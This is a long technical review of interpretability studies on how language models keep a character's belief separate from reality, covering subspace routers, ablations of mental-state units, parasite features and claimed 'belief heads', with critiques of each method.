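Each text ends with an unfinished sentence, which the model completes with a colour. "Anna thinks the cup is" should give "blue" and "In fact the cup is" should give "red". The researchers also used the bare ending "The cup is", which the models completed with the real colour in 75% to 100% of cases.

A model could get many of these right by repeating the last colour it read, so the researchers randomised the order of the two statements and compared accuracy for each order. A related test used prompts such as "Anna paints the cup blue. Ben paints the cup red. Carol sees Anna but not Ben. Carol thinks the cup is". Qwen2.5-3B scored 0.87 overall, but its accuracy differed by 0.28 depending on whether the painter Carol saw came first or last. Three models with about 7 billion parameters did well in either order.

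Mentioning two colours also prevents a model from passing by copying the only one available. In a harder test, about what Anna thinks Ben thinks, a model with 3 billion parameters scored 0.94 when the text mentioned one colour and 0.28 when it mentioned two.

The base models at first tended to repeat the last colour when asked about reality. The researchers therefore put four solved examples before each text, using other verbs and sentence patterns so that the model couldn't learn a rule such as "copy the colour after *believes*". With these examples, the models could answer both kinds of question.

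### Stated and inferred beliefs

The sentence about Anna states what she believes. Carol's belief is different, because the model has to infer it from what she saw. To find out whether both kinds use the same subspace, the researchers ran distributed alignment search once for each. They then tested whether the subspace from one kind of text could change the answers in the other:

transfer = (effect on the other kind − effect of a random subspace) / (effect on its own kind − effect of a random subspace)

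A transfer of 0 means that a subspace found for one kind of belief works no better on the other kind than a random subspace, and 1 means that it works as well on the other kind as on its own. In the base models, transfer was between 0.74 and 0.97. Instruction tuning made transfer uneven in Qwen2.5-7B, where it was only 0.47 from stated beliefs to inferred ones but 0.89 in the other direction. OLMo-2-7B-Instruct showed no such imbalance.

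The researchers conclude that the two kinds of belief are roughly one representation, but the geometry suggests a looser overlap. Each subspace has eight dimensions, and only three of them align even partly, at angles of about 54 to 58 degrees (0 would mean identical and 90 unrelated). The high transfer must come mostly from these three.

The next test changed which painter Carol saw, and the belief the model inferred for her changed in 99% of cases in Qwen2.5-7B, 98.5% in Qwen2.5-14B and 99.5% in Mistral-7B. When the text stated a belief directly, as in "Anna believes the cup is blue", adding a sentence about who saw what left the answer unchanged in every case for the Qwen models and in 95% for Mistral. The researchers take this as evidence that a stated belief enters the value slot directly from the text, while an inferred one enters through the visibility lookback.

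Any model that answers the question about Carol correctly has to change its answer when she sees the other painter, whatever happens inside it. The 99% figure therefore confirms that the models can do the task, but the researchers haven't located the components that carry out the inference.

### The same value slot for both frames

Because one text contained both colours, the researchers could test whether the model stores a believed colour separately from a real one. They trained a subspace to control the answer about Anna's belief, applied it to the question about reality, and then did the reverse.

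| Model | Transfer between belief and reality |
|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.95 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.89 |
| OLMo-2-7B | 0.87 |

A random subspace had almost no effect. Transfer was also high at five layers of Qwen2.5-7B, and it was 0.94 in Qwen2.5-14B with texts about materials instead of colours. The value slot therefore seems to hold "blue" or "red" in the same way whether it is Anna's belief or a fact.

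How surprising this is depends on where the swap takes place, which the paper doesn't make clear. It mostly refers to the token that holds the value, but its methods describe a swap at the answer token. If the swap is at the colour word, exchanging whatever distinguishes "blue" from "red" is almost the same as retyping the word, which should work in either statement. If the swap is at the answer token, at the end of the prompt, the model may already have retrieved the colour and only need to output it. We would expect high transfer in both cases. The result gives no sign of a special store for beliefs, but the test would have had trouble detecting one.

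The same doubt applies to the overlap between stated and inferred beliefs. The evidence for the router is more informative.

### A third colour

To isolate the router, the researchers took a separate text about another object in another colour, such as "Ben believes the bowl is green". They copied a small component of the vector at its last token into the last token of "The cup is", in the text about Anna. There are three possible outcomes:

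| What the copied component holds | Answer about the cup |
|---|---|
| Nothing that matters here | red |
| The colour from the other text | green |
| The belief frame, without a colour | blue |

In every model, the answer changed to "blue" rather than "green" in 100% of cases. The opposite edit, which used a component from a text about reality, worked just as well and changed an answer from Anna's colour to the real one. The new answer is wrong for both original runs, as it was when a patch made a model answer "beer" about Carla's cup, so the patch can't simply have copied it from the other run.

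The routers for belief and reality seem to be largely separate. If they were two settings of a single switch, each router's subspace should work in place of the other. When the researchers swapped the subspaces, the wrong one had at most 16% of the right one's effect in Qwen2.5-14B, and 0% or 1% in Mistral and OLMo-2, the other two main models. The figure reached 20% in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, still below the 30% limit that the researchers had set before running the Mistral and OLMo-2 tests. The two subspaces are also nearly at right angles to each other.

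The belief router isn't tied to one verb. In Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a router trained on "believes" also worked for "reckons" and "is convinced".

### Removing the router

These patches show that a router *can* change the answer, but not that the model uses it when nobody interferes. The researchers therefore removed it from ordinary runs:

h_new = h − P·h

where P keeps the part of the vector that lies in the router's subspace. The table shows accuracy before and after.

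| Model | Question about | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-2-7B | Belief | 0.956 | 0.000 |
| OLMo-2-7B | Reality | 1.000 | 0.022 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Belief | 0.60 | 0.00 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Reality | 0.77 | 0.02 |

When the queried frame's router was removed, the models switched to the other frame's colour instead of choosing at random, which would have left them right about half the time. Removing the other frame's router, or a random subspace of the same size, had little effect.

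This makes sense for questions about belief. If the belief router directs the model to Anna's belief, then without it "Anna thinks the cup is" becomes much like "The cup is", which the models usually complete with the real colour. But by the same reasoning, a model without the reality router should still give the real colour, "red", and these models answered "blue". Setting a subspace to zero is apparently not a neutral edit here, and may itself push the model towards the other frame.

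### Why a probe still finds the frame

In Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a linear probe on the colour words perfectly distinguished those in statements of belief from those in statements of reality at every layer from 1 to 28. This may be surprising if the value slot has no mark for belief or reality.

The two results are compatible because the value slot occupies only a few directions in a vector with thousands of entries. By the time the model processes "blue", attention heads may already have copied information from "Anna believes" to that token, in directions outside the value slot. The probe can read this information even though swapping the value slot doesn't change it.

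The model probably needs this information too. A router at the question can select "blue" only if something distinguishes that token from "red". In lookback terms, the router would be part of the pointer, the frame information at the colour word part of the address, and the colour the payload. The researchers consider the link between router and pointer, but say it needs to be tested on the attention heads' queries and keys. They also haven't tested whether the model uses what the probe reads. If it does, the separation between belief and reality depends on the colour words as well as the router, and their title overstates the role of routing.

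### Paintings, memories and hypotheticals

A cup that isn't green now may have been green yesterday, and it can be green in a painting, a dream, or someone's belief. The linguist Gilles Fauconnier called such contexts mental spaces and argued that language builds them all with one operation. Formal semantics, which studies meaning using logic, treats them separately because they allow different inferences. For example, if Anna believes that the baker is tall, and the baker is in fact Ben, it doesn't follow that she believes Ben is tall.

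Steele, Wen and Han (2026), in *One mechanism for many mental spaces*, asked which of these accounts fits a language model better. They tested three small models, Qwen2.5-3B, Pythia-2.8b and Falcon3-3B. A typical text gave a cup one colour in reality and another in a painting, then mentioned the cup again. Other texts replaced the painting with a belief, a dream, a film, the past, yesterday, a hypothetical, a possibility or reported speech.

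They trained a subspace to control the answer in one kind of context, such as hypotheticals, and applied it unchanged to others. The main results cover counterfactual, belief, fictional and temporal contexts:

| Model | Answers changed, same kind | Answers changed, other kinds | Transfer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 100% | 81–85% | 0.73 |
| Pythia-2.8b | 100% | 92% | 0.89 |
| Falcon3-3B | 100% | 79–84% | 0.71 |

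Random subspaces of the same size changed 28% to 38% of the answers, and the transfer score corrects for this. Steele and colleagues decided in advance to count a transfer score of 0.7 as evidence of a shared mechanism. All three averages met this threshold, though individual runs scored as low as 0.67 for Qwen and 0.66 for Falcon3. A subspace trained on the past also controlled statements about the future in 81% to 90% of cases. Subspaces trained on paintings transferred less well than the others.

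Belief didn't stand out among the directions that mark each context. Directions for contexts with similar meanings, such as "yesterday" and the past, were close together. Belief was grouped with reported speech, and this group was no further from hypotheticals than such groups usually are from each other. This is evidence against a special format for belief, but none of the texts tests the kind of inference about Ben the baker that makes belief special in formal semantics.

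I have doubts about the transfer figures. The text that supplies the patch can contain the colour that counts as success, so a subspace that merely carries a colour would also score well. Steele and colleagues acknowledge that colour leaks through, which is why random subspaces change so many answers. They ran a check with a third colour for paintings, and the patch imported that colour in at most 13% of cases. But they don't report the same check for transfer from one kind of context to another.

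The other doubt concerns model size. In their work on Anna's cup, the same researchers found that Qwen2.5-3B, their main model here, could not reliably keep a belief separate from a conflicting reality, even when given solved examples. Its activations may distinguish the two frames without the model being able to use the distinction properly.

### The heads that write the colours

To see how the colours reach the output, Steele and colleagues measured how much each attention head directly raises the score of each colour word. A few late heads contributed most, in layers 31 to 33 of 36 in Qwen, 16 to 20 of 32 in Pythia and 19 to 21 of 22 in Falcon3. The top eight heads for the painted colour and the top eight for the real colour did not overlap in any model.

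The different non-actual contexts also do not consistently share attention heads. The claim of one mechanism therefore applies to the subspace that selects a context, not to a complete circuit.

Steele and colleagues also write that the router acts through these late heads. For Qwen, that is hard to reconcile with their set-up, because they patch at layer 34, after the heads have run. The heads may pass on the model's normal choice of colour, but they can't explain the effect of a later patch.

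### Cups, people and contexts

A text can mention several entities in several contexts, so the model has to combine the two. Steele and colleagues found that the combination is close to simple addition. If v(e, s) is the vector for entity e in context s, then

v(e, s) ≈ m + a(e) + b(s)

where m is the average vector, a(e) depends only on the entity and b(s) only on the context. Suppose the cup is (2, 0) in reality and (2, 1) in the painting. If the bowl is (5, 0) in reality, addition predicts (5, 1) for the painted bowl, because the painting adds the same amount to both. This formula accounted for 92% to 95% of the variation in the three models, and the directions for entities were nearly at right angles to those for contexts.

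The structure resembles Feng and Steinhardt's formula, which adds a binding ID to the vector of a name or country to mark which pair it belongs to. But b(s) marks the context in which a statement holds.

The mark for a context, such as a painting or a film, is also much the same for different entities. A direction that distinguished painting from reality at the word "cup" did so at "bowl" with 88% to 100% accuracy. In Qwen and Pythia, a direction that marks the context transferred almost perfectly between people and objects when the property, such as size, stayed the same.

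When a text gave two objects a real and a painted colour each, a probe at one object's name could read the other object's colours almost as well as its own. The small difference vanished after about 16 sentences of filler. So the model may not keep a table of who has which colour where. Steele and colleagues conclude that it goes back to the source text when asked, much as the experiments with boxes suggested.

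### Reporting a colour and reasoning from it

If the model has a record of the cup's colour, changing that record should also change whatever the model infers from it. Steele and colleagues tested this with a rule that sends blue and green things to Anna, and red and brown things to Ben. They trained one subspace to change the colour that Qwen2.5-3B reports, and another to change the person it names.

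| Subspace trained on | Reported colour changed | Person changed |
|---|---|---|
| The colour | 100% | 0% |
| The person | 32% | 100% |

The separation was weaker in Falcon3, where the colour subspace also changed the person in 49% of cases. Pythia couldn't apply the rule at all.

The researchers see this as a separation between the value a model reports and the value it reasons with. A less interesting possibility is that the first subspace affects only which colour word the model is about to produce, and the second only which name. Either way, an intervention on the value slot that controls what the model answers when asked for Anna's colour may not control what it would infer from her belief, such as which cup she will pick up. None of the experiments on belief tests such a prediction.

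### Contexts inside contexts

Contexts can also combine, as in "Alice used to believe the cup was blue," which is about both a belief and the past. In Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, subspaces for the values of Alice's past and present beliefs were almost completely interchangeable, with a transfer of at least 0.90. But in two sizes of Qwen2.5 and in OLMo-2-7B-Instruct, the routers for the two beliefs couldn't replace each other at all.

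The same pattern appeared for a painting of a photograph, a photograph of a painting, and a painting inside a belief. In each case the combined context seems to use the ordinary value slot and a new router.

Beliefs about beliefs fit this pattern too, though the evidence is thinner. In Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a subspace trained on what Anna believes transferred at 0.90 to what Anna thinks Ben believes. The nested question had its own router in Qwen2.5-14B, the only model where this could be tested. Base models usually failed such questions by giving the real colour. But the 7B and 14B versions of Qwen2.5 got nearly all of them right when the prompt led them through the two steps, first Ben's belief and then Anna's view of it, which suggests that they can do each step but need a cue to combine them.

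Possibility was an exception. After "X might believe the cup is blue", models often gave the colour X actually believes it is, as if the sentence had not introduced a new context.

### One router or many?

The work on Anna's cup found separate routers for belief and reality, while the companion paper describes one router for belief, hypotheticals, fiction and time. Steele and colleagues point out that the two results are compatible because they concern different contrasts. The shared subspace moves the answer away from reality, whichever non-actual context the text describes, while the separate routers distinguish a non-actual context from reality.

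Beliefs and counterfactuals can share a subspace while reality has a separate router. Suppose one direction at the question represents "use the non-actual context" and another represents "use the real world". "Anna thinks" and "if things were different" would both activate the first direction, so a subspace trained on one would work for the other. "In fact" would activate the second direction, so the router for reality would be separate.

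But if the text contains both Anna's belief and a painting, "use the non-actual context" isn't enough to find the right colour, and the question must also specify which context. Steele and colleagues leave open whether the routers for two such contexts would separate if a text contrasted them. Their nested examples suggest the routers might, since past and present belief are both non-actual but have different routers.

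The direction that distributed alignment search finds therefore depends on the contrast in its training texts. If the texts contrast a hypothetical with reality, the search can succeed by finding a direction that all non-actual contexts share. If they contrast past with present belief, it has to find a direction that distinguishes those two. I think "one shared router" is best read as meaning that the routers share a component, and that they may also have other components that identify a particular context or person. No experiment has yet tested whether the belief router can select between Anna's belief and Ben's when the text contains both.

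### Is the router the model's own?

A search for a subspace could find one that controls the answer but isn't part of the model's own mechanism. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved an extreme version of this, in which a search that may use any reversible function to translate between activations and an algorithm's variables can match practically any network to any algorithm. In one experiment on completing sentences like "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", the search reached an interchange intervention accuracy of 100% even on language models with random weights, which can't do the task. The match failed when tested on names that hadn't appeared in the search.

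Steele, Wen and Han reply that their search can only rotate the activations and select a few directions, which rules out the functions the proof relies on. They also subtract the effect of random subspaces, and point to results they wouldn't expect from a mere fit, such as that the belief and reality routers can't replace each other. Their main evidence is that removing a router from an ordinary run ruins the answer.

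The restriction to rotations is a good answer to the proof. It is also a reasonable assumption about language models because, according to *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025), nobody had yet found a causal variable that a pretrained large language model represents non-linearly. But Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) show in *Parasite Features* that linear searches can go wrong too.

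To put their basic example into numbers, suppose a vector has two entries. The first is −3 for "man" and 3 for "woman", and no later part of the model reads it. The second is negative for singular subjects and positive for plural ones, and determines whether the model writes "is" or "are". "Man" could then be (−3, −1) and "woman" (3, −1), and the model writes "is" after both.

Suppose we now swap only the part that lies along the diagonal, from "woman" into "man". This adds 3 to both entries and gives (0, 2). The second entry is now positive, so the model outputs "are". The swap has linked an entry that the model doesn't use to one that it does, which makes gender appear to control the verb.

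Sutter and colleagues found parasite features in real models. In Pythia-1b, they found a subspace through which the gender of a subject controlled the number of the verb, and in Llama-3.1-8B, one that seemed to represent carrying the one when adding numbers. Their search was slightly more flexible than a rotation because it could also stretch and combine two of the rotated dimensions. Plain rotations did much worse on both tasks. But they prove that a rotation can also find parasite features under stricter conditions.

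A parasite could in principle produce the router's perfect scores. It would need one direction that distinguishes texts about beliefs from texts about reality, and another that makes the model choose the other colour. The comparison with random subspaces doesn't exclude this, because random subspaces aren't optimised to change the answer. A search trained on an arbitrary target would be a fairer baseline.

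The two cases differ in what happens when the subspace is removed. When Sutter and colleagues removed the subspace for carrying the one, Llama's accuracy at addition fell only from 99.1% to 98.8%. Removing the belief router from OLMo-2 reduced accuracy from 95.6% to zero, so the router must contain something that the model relies on. But the model may use only part of it, because the router could combine a direction that selects between the colours with one that the model ignores. Sutter and colleagues check for this by moving the activations across the learned subspace and mapping how the answer changes. If the feature is genuine, each prompt already lies in the region that produces its own answer. Steele, Wen and Han don't report such a map for their routers.

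One of their controls also failed. Copying the belief component into a question that already asks about belief should change nothing, but in the Qwen models it partly disrupted the answer. They suspect that the copied component puts the activations into a state that doesn't occur in normal use. Mistral kept its original answer in 66.7% of cases, hardly more than the 63.3% with a random subspace, so the control provides little evidence for that model.

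The evidence is also narrow. The belief experiments use a few short templates, a handful of colours and models with at most 14 billion parameters, and most of the work on other contexts uses models with about 3 billion. The tests on larger models, such as GPT-4o, cover only their answers. Both papers come from the same three researchers, appeared within days of each other, and rely on each other for part of the argument. The router is the better supported of their two main findings. A replication by another group should first test the effect of removing it in longer stories where several characters disagree.

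## What happens to entity tracking when units for mental-state stories are disabled

The experiments on Anna's cup removed a small subspace and measured the effect on questions about that cup. A broader test disables the units that respond most distinctively to stories about minds and measures many abilities. If those units belonged to a separate system for mindreading, the model should still correctly report what is in Box 1 without them.

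### A method from brain imaging

Neuroscientists use a procedure called a functional localizer to find the brain regions involved in an ability. For mindreading, they scan people who are reading two kinds of story. In one kind, someone has a false belief. In the other, a photograph or some other record is out of date. Here is one of each, adapted for language models:

- Tom drops his keys in a bowl and goes for a run. While he is out, Mia puts them in a drawer. Where will Tom look first?
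- A transit agency printed a bus schedule last month. Yesterday it made Route 9 depart an hour later. Does the printed schedule have Route 9 departing earlier or later?

Answering either question requires keeping an outdated state separate from the current one, but only Tom has a mind. Regions that are more active during Tom's story may therefore be involved in mindreading, not just in memory or reading.

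AlKhamissi and colleagues brought the method to language models in 2024. Tsvilodub, Klumpp and colleagues (2026), in *On Emergent Social World Models*, use it as follows:

1. Give the model both kinds of story and record the output vector of every layer, at the last token before the answer. Each entry of each vector counts as one unit.
2. For each unit, compute t = (mean for belief stories − mean for control stories) / √(s₁²/n₁ + s₂²/n₂), where s² is the variance and n the number of stories of each kind.
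3. Keep the units whose difference is statistically significant. If they exceed 1% of all units, keep only the 1% with the largest t, positive or negative.
4. Set these units to zero and test the model again.
5. As a control, set an equal number of units to zero whose activity hardly differs between the two kinds of story.

Suppose a unit averages 2.0 on belief stories and 1.4 on the others, with a variance of 1 for both. With 100 stories of each kind, t is about 4.2, which is strong evidence of a difference. With 10 of each, t is about 1.3, which could easily arise by chance.

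Zeroing entries in step 4 is imprecise. A layer's output is normally the residual stream, so zeroing an entry deletes everything earlier layers wrote there. Information needn't line up with single entries, so each zero may remove a little information about many different things.

### Ten stories of each kind

An earlier study by Jamaa, AlKhamissi and colleagues (2025) gives reason for caution. *Evaluating Contrast Localizer for Identifying Causal Units in Social & Mathematical Tasks* used ten false-belief and ten photograph stories to select 1% of the units in each of 11 language models. Zeroing those units did not lower accuracy on three sets of mindreading questions significantly more than zeroing control units did, whether the researchers chose the controls at random or for their low t-values.

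They also selected units for mathematics by contrasting sums with large numbers and sums with small ones. Zeroing these units did more damage on all three sets of mindreading questions than zeroing the mindreading units, so the selection evidently hadn't isolated anything specific to mindreading. With so few stories, this may be a failure of the localizer rather than a fact about the models.

### Four larger sets of stories

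Tsvilodub and colleagues had GPT-5 write 1,400 new stories based on material from brain-imaging studies. They form four suites:

- **LatentBeliefs** contrasts stories about false beliefs and desires with outdated records, descriptions of people and things, and mechanical causes, such as a bottle bursting in a freezer.
- **CommunicativeIntent** contrasts deceptive and ironic remarks with literal and meaningless ones.
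- **GameBeliefs** uses games about dividing or investing money. The story is the same in both conditions, but one question is about what a player believes and the other about how much money the player ends up with.
- **MoralIntent** contrasts knowingly harming someone with accidentally harming oneself.

For the first two suites, the researchers selected units in two ways. The simple method compares all the mental-state stories, pooled together, with all the controls. The conjunctive method ranks each unit by its weakest contrast between any kind of mental-state story and any kind of control. A unit that responds to any mention of a person might distinguish a story about Tom from a bus schedule, but it would rank low under the conjunctive method because it would also respond to a description of Nora's yellow raincoat. Two more selections, which combine suites, bring the total to eight.

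The researchers zeroed each selection in 20 models with 7 to 72 billion parameters, from the Qwen2.5, Llama, Falcon 3 and Gemma 2 families. They mainly wanted to know whether mindreading shares units with pragmatics, the ability to understand what a speaker means beyond the literal words. For comparison, they ran two linguistic tests, one on grammar and one on whether one sentence follows from another. The table shows averages over all models and selections, with 95% credible intervals.

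| Tests | Drop after zeroing the selected units | Extra drop compared with control units |
|---|---|---|
| Mindreading | 0.25 [0.14, 0.35] | 0.06 [0.02, 0.11] |
| Pragmatics | 0.30 [0.20, 0.39] | 0.07 [0.02, 0.12] |
| Linguistic | 0.13 [−0.10, 0.35] | |

These are regression coefficients, not percentage points. On the log-odds scale that such regressions normally use, a model with 70% accuracy on mindreading would fall to about 64.5% with the mental-state units zeroed, and to about 66% with the control units zeroed. Zeroing the control units, which have nothing to do with the contrast, therefore does roughly three-quarters as much damage to mindreading as zeroing the mental-state units.

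The interval for the linguistic result includes both zero and a drop as large as the one for mindreading, so the result doesn't show that language was unaffected. A direct comparison between pragmatics and the linguistic tests was also inconclusive, at 0.17 [−0.07, 0.41].

The averages hide large differences between the selections:

| Selection | Drop in mindreading | Extra drop compared with control units |
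|---|---|---|
| GameBeliefs | 0.59 [0.46, 0.73] | 0.49 [0.36, 0.61] |
| LatentBeliefs, simple | 0.34 [0.20, 0.47] | 0.27 [0.14, 0.40] |
| LatentBeliefs, conjunctive | 0.26 [0.13, 0.40] | 0.14 [0.00, 0.27] |
| All four suites | 0.22 [0.09, 0.36] | −0.05 [−0.19, 0.08] |
| MoralIntent | 0.19 [0.05, 0.32] | −0.11 [−0.24, 0.02] |
| CommunicativeIntent, simple | 0.14 [0.01, 0.28] | −0.05 [−0.19, 0.08] |
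| LatentBeliefs and CommunicativeIntent, conjunctive | 0.14 [0.01, 0.28] | −0.04 [−0.17, 0.09] |
| CommunicativeIntent, conjunctive | 0.08 [−0.05, 0.22] | −0.12 [−0.24, 0.02] |

Only the first three selections beat their controls, and the third only just did. For these three, the effect on mindreading is much larger than background damage. But GameBeliefs, the strongest, is the only selection that clearly lowered the linguistic scores (0.36 [0.06, 0.64]). The simple LatentBeliefs selection is probably the best evidence that some of these units matter especially for mindreading and pragmatics.

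### The boxes suffer too

In an appendix, Tsvilodub and colleagues asked whether the same units also support more general skills. They tested 13 of the models, from the Falcon 3, Llama and Qwen2.5 families, on 670 items from Kim and Schuster's boxes task, which they turned into multiple choice. The model reads descriptions of several boxes and completes "Box X contains" by choosing from the contents of all the boxes. Every option appears in the text, so the model has to know which contents go with which box.

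Zeroing the mental-state units hurt performance on the boxes task about as much as on mindreading and pragmatics. For most selections of units, including GameBeliefs and both versions of LatentBeliefs, performance dropped most on the boxes task.

The comparison task was analogical reasoning. In the verbal version, a model sees "clothing" paired with "jacket" and must choose "pigeon" or "dog" to pair with "bird". In the other version, it must decide which of two stories is more analogous to a third, or whether both are equally analogous. Scores on this task fell less with the GameBeliefs units zeroed, and followed a different pattern with the conjunctive CommunicativeIntent selection. Tsvilodub and colleagues suggest that mindreading and pragmatics may rely on shared entity-tracking mechanisms, alongside mechanisms for social reasoning, and that analogy is less likely to be part of either.

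These effects appear only in charts, and the regression doesn't cover the new tasks. The difference between disabling these units and disabling the control units, which was very small on average for mindreading, matters at least as much here. The results also combine boxes whose contents changed with boxes whose contents stayed the same, so disabling the units might impair binding, tracking changes, or both.

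The ranking of the tasks may partly reflect how many options each one has. Suppose an ablation moves a model halfway from 90% accuracy to guessing. Accuracy would fall to 70% on a task with two options, where guessing gives 50%, but to 52% on the task with seven boxes, where guessing gives 14%. The same loss of ability would look almost twice as large on the boxes task. The fact that accuracy fell on the boxes task is therefore more informative than the fact that it fell most there.

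### What the units might be doing

Shared tracking machinery would explain the result well. To answer the question about Tom, a model has to bind the keys first to the bowl and then to the drawer. If the selected units carry ordering IDs or similar addresses, disabling them would make it hard for the model to find either Tom's keys or the contents of Box 1. This is plausible because, in the experiments on Bob and Carla, the model finds a character's drink through ordering IDs.

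The more modest explanation is that zeroing units damages the model generally. Zeroing even the control units lowered mindreading scores, and keeping seven boxes apart may be easy to disrupt. The weaker effect on analogies is some evidence against this, but choosing "pigeon" requires little more than a few words of the text. A damaged model might still manage that while failing to retrieve details from a longer passage.

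The selection may also have picked up units that respond to other differences between the stories or questions. In LatentBeliefs, Tom's keys move from one place to another, but nothing changes in the description of Nora's raincoat. GameBeliefs avoids this problem by using the same story in both conditions, but its two questions call for different kinds of answers. The options after "Ben evidently believes that" are explanations, such as that Nora is trying to cheat him, while the options after "Ben will now have" are amounts of money. The researchers record the activations just before the answer, so some of the units may reflect what kind of answer is coming.

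Of these explanations, general damage fits the results for the strongest unit selections least well, because disabling their control units harmed mindreading far less. It is harder to choose between shared tracking and story comprehension, because the boxes task requires both.

### Ablations that could separate them

To test for general damage, researchers could match the control units to the selected ones by layer and typical activation size, and set each unit to its average activation instead of zero. If performance on the box task still fell more when the selected units were disabled, general damage would no longer be a good explanation.

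Reducing the number of boxes would separate tracking from comprehension. With only one box, the model must still read the text and answer questions, but it can't confuse that box with another. If zeroing the units harmed answers on seven-box texts but not on one-box texts, the units would be involved in binding. If it harmed both, they would have a more basic function.

The reverse ablation would disable an entity-tracking circuit and then test the model on questions about beliefs. The 72 heads that find the right box in Llama-7B are an obvious target, and *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026) gives the layer and number of many of them. But the groups of heads overlap, so removing one also damages the others. Head 23 of layer 11, for example, is among the structure readers, the position detectors and the position transmitters. Llama-7B is probably also too weak for this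 test, since even the newer Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct mostly failed the restaurant questions when visibility mattered. The circuit that Tang and colleagues traced for added objects in CodeLlama-13B is closer to what a false-belief story requires, because things move in those stories, but a larger model that handles both tasks would be better still.

In such a model, researchers could ask three questions about Tom's story: where he put the keys, where they are now, and where he will look for them. If disabling the circuit spoiled all three answers, the model would need ordinary tracking to answer the question about belief. A dedicated faculty could still exist, because it might take the tracked facts as input and fail without them. Evidence for one would require an ablation that spoils only the answer about where Tom will look.

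### "Belief heads" in Pythia and OLMo

A result from August 2026 looks at first like such a dissociation. Wang, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanist*, built an AI system that proposes hypotheses about language models and runs the experiments to test them. In one study, the system looked for attention heads involved in beliefs, using unfinished sentences that amount to three kinds of question:

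- **World knowledge:** Where is the 2026 World Cup final?
- **Reality despite a belief:** James believes that the final is in Los Angeles. Where is it really?
- **Attributed belief:** James believes that the final is in Los Angeles. Where does he think it is?

The right answers are New Jersey, New Jersey and Los Angeles. (The researchers call the second kind "personal belief", meaning the model's own.)

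Mechanist ranked the heads by how sensitive the right answer is to their weights. For each weight θ, it averaged (∂s/∂θ)² over the prompts, where s is the log probability of the right answer, to get a Fisher score. It then combined the scores within each head. For each kind of belief question, it took the top heads, excluded those strongly associated with world knowledge, and set the outputs of the remaining top heads to zero. These are the results for Pythia-1B. Guessing gives 0.5, and lower perplexity means the model predicts ordinary text better.

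| Heads set to zero | Attributed belief | Reality despite a belief | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.86 | 0.78 | 7.96 |
| One head in layer 4 | 0.34 | 0.71 | 8.05 |
| Three heads in layers 7, 9 and 12 | 1.00 | 0.21 | 8.23 |

Zeroing random heads, or the same number of random weights, changed little. Mechanist also found a single head for attributed belief in Pythia-2.8B and in two sizes of OLMo. The larger models needed about 25 heads for questions about reality.

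This intervention is precise compared with zeroing 1% of a model's units, and the double pattern is striking. But the prompts allow an explanation that doesn't involve belief. Los Angeles is the only candidate city in the text, so a model can answer the question about James by copying it. To answer the question about reality, the model must instead recall New Jersey from its weights. The head in layer 4 might therefore copy from the text, while the other three promote recall. Disabling the layer 4 head would then make the model recall the true answer even when asked about James, and disabling the other three would make it copy Los Angeles every time. That would produce scores below 0.5 in one column and 1.00 in the other, as in the table. The texts in *Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot* avoid this problem because they mention both colours of the cup.

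Wang and colleagues also increased the output of these heads, choosing which to boost based on the kind of question. This improved accuracy by 8.8 percentage points in Pythia-1B and 15.3 in Pythia-410M. But Pythia-410M is the model in which Mechanist could not cleanly locate the heads, so the improvement is poor evidence that the heads are specialised for belief.

None of the controls tests ordinary binding. The questions about world knowledge don't require the model to retrieve anything from the text, and perplexity is averaged over all kinds of text, so it might barely change if the model lost a skill it seldom needs. One simple check would be to replace James with an old brochure that places the final in Los Angeles, and ask where the final is according to the brochure. Another would be to describe a map in one box and a coin in a second, and ask which box holds the coin, which should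 be easy enough for a model of this size. If zeroing the head in layer 4 also spoiled those answers, "belief head" would be the wrong name for it.

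## Is tracking agents a special case of binding entities?

Replacing James with a brochure would show whether one attention head treats a believer differently from an object. The same question applies to everything else models do with beliefs. The table compares the main experiments on beliefs with those on people, shapes, products and boxes.

| Entities | What the model binds | How it finds the answer | Models | Kind of evidence |
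|---|---|---|---|---|
| People; coloured shapes | A country to a person; a shape to a colour | Matches binding IDs | LLaMA-30B, LLaMA-13B | Swapping labels |
| Boxes with fixed contents | An object to a box | Passes on the object's place in the list, then fetches the object | Llama-7B and three fine-tuned versions | Circuit search, patching |
| Boxes with changing contents | An object to a box, plus a mark for removal | Gathers the relevant sentences at the end | CodeLlama-13B, Llama-3.1-70B | Probes, path patching, deleting marks |
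| People and products with several attributes | An attribute to an entity and a relation | Uses two indices to find a cell | Llama3-8B-Instruct, Qwen3-8B | Steering |
| Bob and Carla | A drink to a character and a container | Lookbacks for binding and answer, and probably one for visibility | Llama-3-70B-Instruct, Llama-3.1-405B-Instruct, Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct | Patching |
| Anna's cup | A colour to a cup, as believed or as real | A router selects the frame | Qwen2.5-7B and 14B, Mistral-7B, OLMo-2-7B | Swapping and removing subspaces |
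| A cup in a painting, a film or the past | A colour to a cup in a context | A router that contexts partly share | Qwen2.5-3B, Pythia-2.8b, Falcon3-3B | Swapping subspaces |

In each case the model marks items as it reads and uses the marks to find the right item when it reaches the question. The marks take up only a small part of each vector. The model relies heavily on order of mention to find the right item, for boxes as well as for Bob and Carla.

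The marks have to identify different things in different tasks. To find a country, the model needs only the right person, but to find Laura's job it needs the person and the relation. To find Carla's coffee it needs the character and the container, and to find Anna's blue it needs something that separates her belief from reality. When Bob can see Carla, the model also has to work out that her action adds to what he knows, and questions about boxes don't require anything quite like that.

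The models differ too. None of the models in the two rows about boxes appears in the rows about beliefs.

### What "special case" could mean

Someone who calls agent-tracking a special case of entity binding could mean any of four things:

- Models use the same format for what agents believe and for the properties of things.
- The same components handle both.
- Models learn the machinery for things first, and later use it for agents.
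- Tracking agents takes nothing beyond this machinery.

The evidence for a shared format is good. Labels from coloured shapes could usually distinguish three people's homes, and products formed the same kind of grid as people. Llama-3-70B uses ordering IDs to find Carla's coffee, much as smaller models find the object in a box.

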